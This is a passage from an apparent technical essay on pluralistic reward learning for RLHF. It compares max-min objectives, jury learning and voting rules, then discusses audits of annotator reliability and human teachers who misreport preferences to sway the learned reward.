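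The minority's large gain, with no apparent loss to the majority, may not come only from the max-min objective, because the max-min model appears to have learned from groups of equal size. Its advantage over a single reward that also learned from equal groups was between 1 and 8 points across three pairs of groups. The tests used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that max-min training serves the minority worse as its share of the data falls. Max-min can give a small group full weight in the objective, but the group's reward model still has few answers to learn from.

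#### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide how many jury seats each group of annotators gets. The system learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment's toxicity. It repeatedly draws juries with the chosen makeup, averages each jury's predicted ratings, and takes the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. If a jury averaged the rewards in the patient example, the frank but kind answer would win once the smaller group had more than 37.5% of the seats.

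Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for this system. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in a large toxicity dataset, and changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the composition of the jury matters in practice, but not that the new classifications were better, which would depend on whose standard we used. The developer still has to choose the jury, though the method makes that choice visible.

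#### Choosing a voting rule

Voting rules avoid the problem of comparing one group's rewards with another's, because they need only each person's ranking. They can still disagree with one another. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which 8 voters rank A first, 9 rank B first and 6 rank C first:

- Instant runoff eliminates C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11.
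- The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- Ranked pairs looks at the majorities, which form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. It drops the narrowest result, and B wins.

Developers already use such rules without naming them. As explained earlier, pooled reward learning ranks answers by their Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that taking a majority vote on each comparison before fitting the reward instead gives Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat.

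None of these rules automatically protects a minority. In the patient example, 80% of people rank the blunt answer first, and it wins under all four.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) combines a jury with an explicit vote. The method represents each person's reward as a weighted mixture of a small set of basic reward functions, so fitting a new person's weights takes only a few comparisons. For each prompt, the system generates several candidate answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, the developer recruits new jurors and fits their weights without retraining the rest.

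Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because near-copies of an answer don't split its support, as they can under plurality voting, where the answer with the most first-place votes wins. For example, if 52% of people prefer answer A to answer B but divide evenly between two versions of A, B wins the plurality vote with 48%.

Multiplying all of a juror's weights by the same positive number doesn't change that juror's ranking, and Freedman points out that this number plays the role of β, the reliability parameter, when the learner fits the weights. β therefore doesn't affect the vote. A careless juror's ranking will be harder to estimate, but it counts as much as a careful juror's. That seems right for questions about ends but wrong for questions of fact, since a juror who believes a falsehood also gets a full vote. A developer could have experts remove inaccurate candidates before the jury votes,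 although the example of the blunt and gentle answers shows that this won't always be neutral.

Freedman tested the method on simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and specified their moral outlooks by hand. When all 30 jurors came from one century, there were seven cases out of nine in which four voting rules usually elected the same answer. With jurors from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions. On marriage, plurality and instant runoff most often elected the sixteenth-century jurors' favourite, while Borda and Copeland elected the twentieth-century jurors' favourite. The test can't predict how real people would vote, but it shows that the choice of rule matters most when the jury is most diverse.

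#### What one comparison per person cannot reveal

The choice of rule also affects what data the developer needs. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a rule that favours equality would choose the first. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can reliably make that choice, because a population that is indifferent between two answers and one that is strongly but evenly divided both produce a 50–50 vote. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough. Developers who want anything other than an average therefore need to ask each person for more than one comparison and record who made each one.

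Even the highest average is hard to find from such data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same large β, the best any rule can guarantee from one comparison per person is roughly 2/β of the highest possible average. The guarantee gets worse as people become more reliable, because their mistakes no longer reveal how strongly they feel.

### Limits on queries and audits of β

Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so that a learner asks some groups too rarely and misses their perspectives. Prices could have a similar effect if experts charge more partly because they belong to privileged groups. Freedman and colleagues propose fairness constraints on how the learner allocates its questions and audits of the estimated β values for demographic bias. They give no figures for the loss of accuracy, but we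 can estimate it from the earlier formulas.

Suppose two groups share a reward, and their members have β's of 2 and 1. On close comparisons, information is proportional to β², so an answer from the first group is worth four from the second. If accuracy were the only concern, the learner would ask only the first group. Reserving some questions for the second has these costs:

| Share reserved for the less reliable group | Increase in the reward's error | Extra answers needed to make up for it |
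|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 18% |
| 50% | 26% | 60% |

On comparisons with large gaps, where less reliable teachers can be the more informative ones, the cost could be zero or negative.

These losses follow from the assumption that everyone shares a reward. If the second group has a low β because it wants something different, the constraint gives the learner information about a reward it would otherwise have missed. But a constraint on questions doesn't protect the group's influence on the result, because the learner can ask a minority 20% of the questions and then discount the answers. The developer also has to limit how much the weights on different groups' answers can differ, or fit a separate reward for the minority.

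An audit instead uses up part of the answer budget. Detecting the difference between a group that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 75% of the time takes about 560 answers to gold questions from each group, preferably spread over many people. With a budget of 10,000 answers, auditing both groups leaves 11% fewer for learning and raises the reward's error by about 6%.

If the audit finds that one group agrees less with the majority but does as well as others on gold questions and repeated questions, the group's low β probably reflects different values, and raising it should reduce accuracy very little. If the group also does worse on fair gold questions, equal weights reduce accuracy on factual questions. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, they reduced it by five percentage points. A developer could accept that loss, or keep unequal weights for factual questions and use equal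 weights for questions about goals.

### Teachers who try to change the result

All these methods assume that teachers answer honestly. But a teacher who knows how the learner combines answers may do better by misreporting. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which one person thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the first person reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, which is closer to the score they wanted. The median would be 6 either way, so the first person would gain nothing by exaggerating.

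A teacher can exaggerate their preferences across many pairwise comparisons, even though a single comparison has no scale on which to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features, which we can call accuracy and gentleness. Answer A scores ½ on both, and answer B scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on gentleness. One teacher cares only about accuracy and the other only about gentleness. If both are honest, A wins with a total reward of 1 to B's ¾. If the first teacher pretends to dislike gentleness as much as they like accuracy, A's apparent total falls to ½, so B wins and the first teacher's real reward rises from ½ to ¾. The same lie also works against max-min in a similar example, because it makes the liar look like the worst-off person under A.

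A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k teachers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among such rules. With ten teachers, a strategyproof method could therefore lose 90% of the achievable reward.

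They avoid this limit by assuming that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Their method fits reward weights to each teacher's answers, takes the median teacher's weight on each feature, and chooses the policy cautiously to allow for estimation error. The most a teacher can gain by lying then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers from each teacher. They offer proofs but no experiments.

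The median doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels, which is a serious drawback. If 80 people give a feature a weight of 1 and 20 give it −5, the average is −0.2, but the median is 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their policy approaches the best average reward as the number of teachers grows, but the proof treats the median as approaching the average. That is true when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not when they are split as unevenly as in this example.

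Reliability weighting creates a different temptation, to copy the consensus. In the earlier example of 80 people and 20, the groups differ on 30% of questions, so a minority member who answers honestly gets a weight of 0.75. If that person copies the majority on most of those questions and dissents only on the 3% they care about most, their weight rises to 2.48. This more than triples their influence on the questions they care about most, but the learner no longer sees their dissent on the other 27%.

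Paid teachers have a simpler reason to copy. Probably most of them care more about keeping the work than about how the chatbot behaves, so if a company selects them by their agreement with its researchers, they may try to guess what the researchers think. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Hao and Duan that rewards honesty by shifting weight over time towards the most accurate teacher. On questions of taste, though, such a method needs a measure of accuracy that doesn't penalise honest dissent.

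Keeping the weights secret would make them harder to exploit, but Conitzer and colleagues caution against relying on people not knowing them. It is safer to base the weights on factual questions with known answers and on whether people give the same answer when asked again, so that copying the majority's tastes earns no extra influence.
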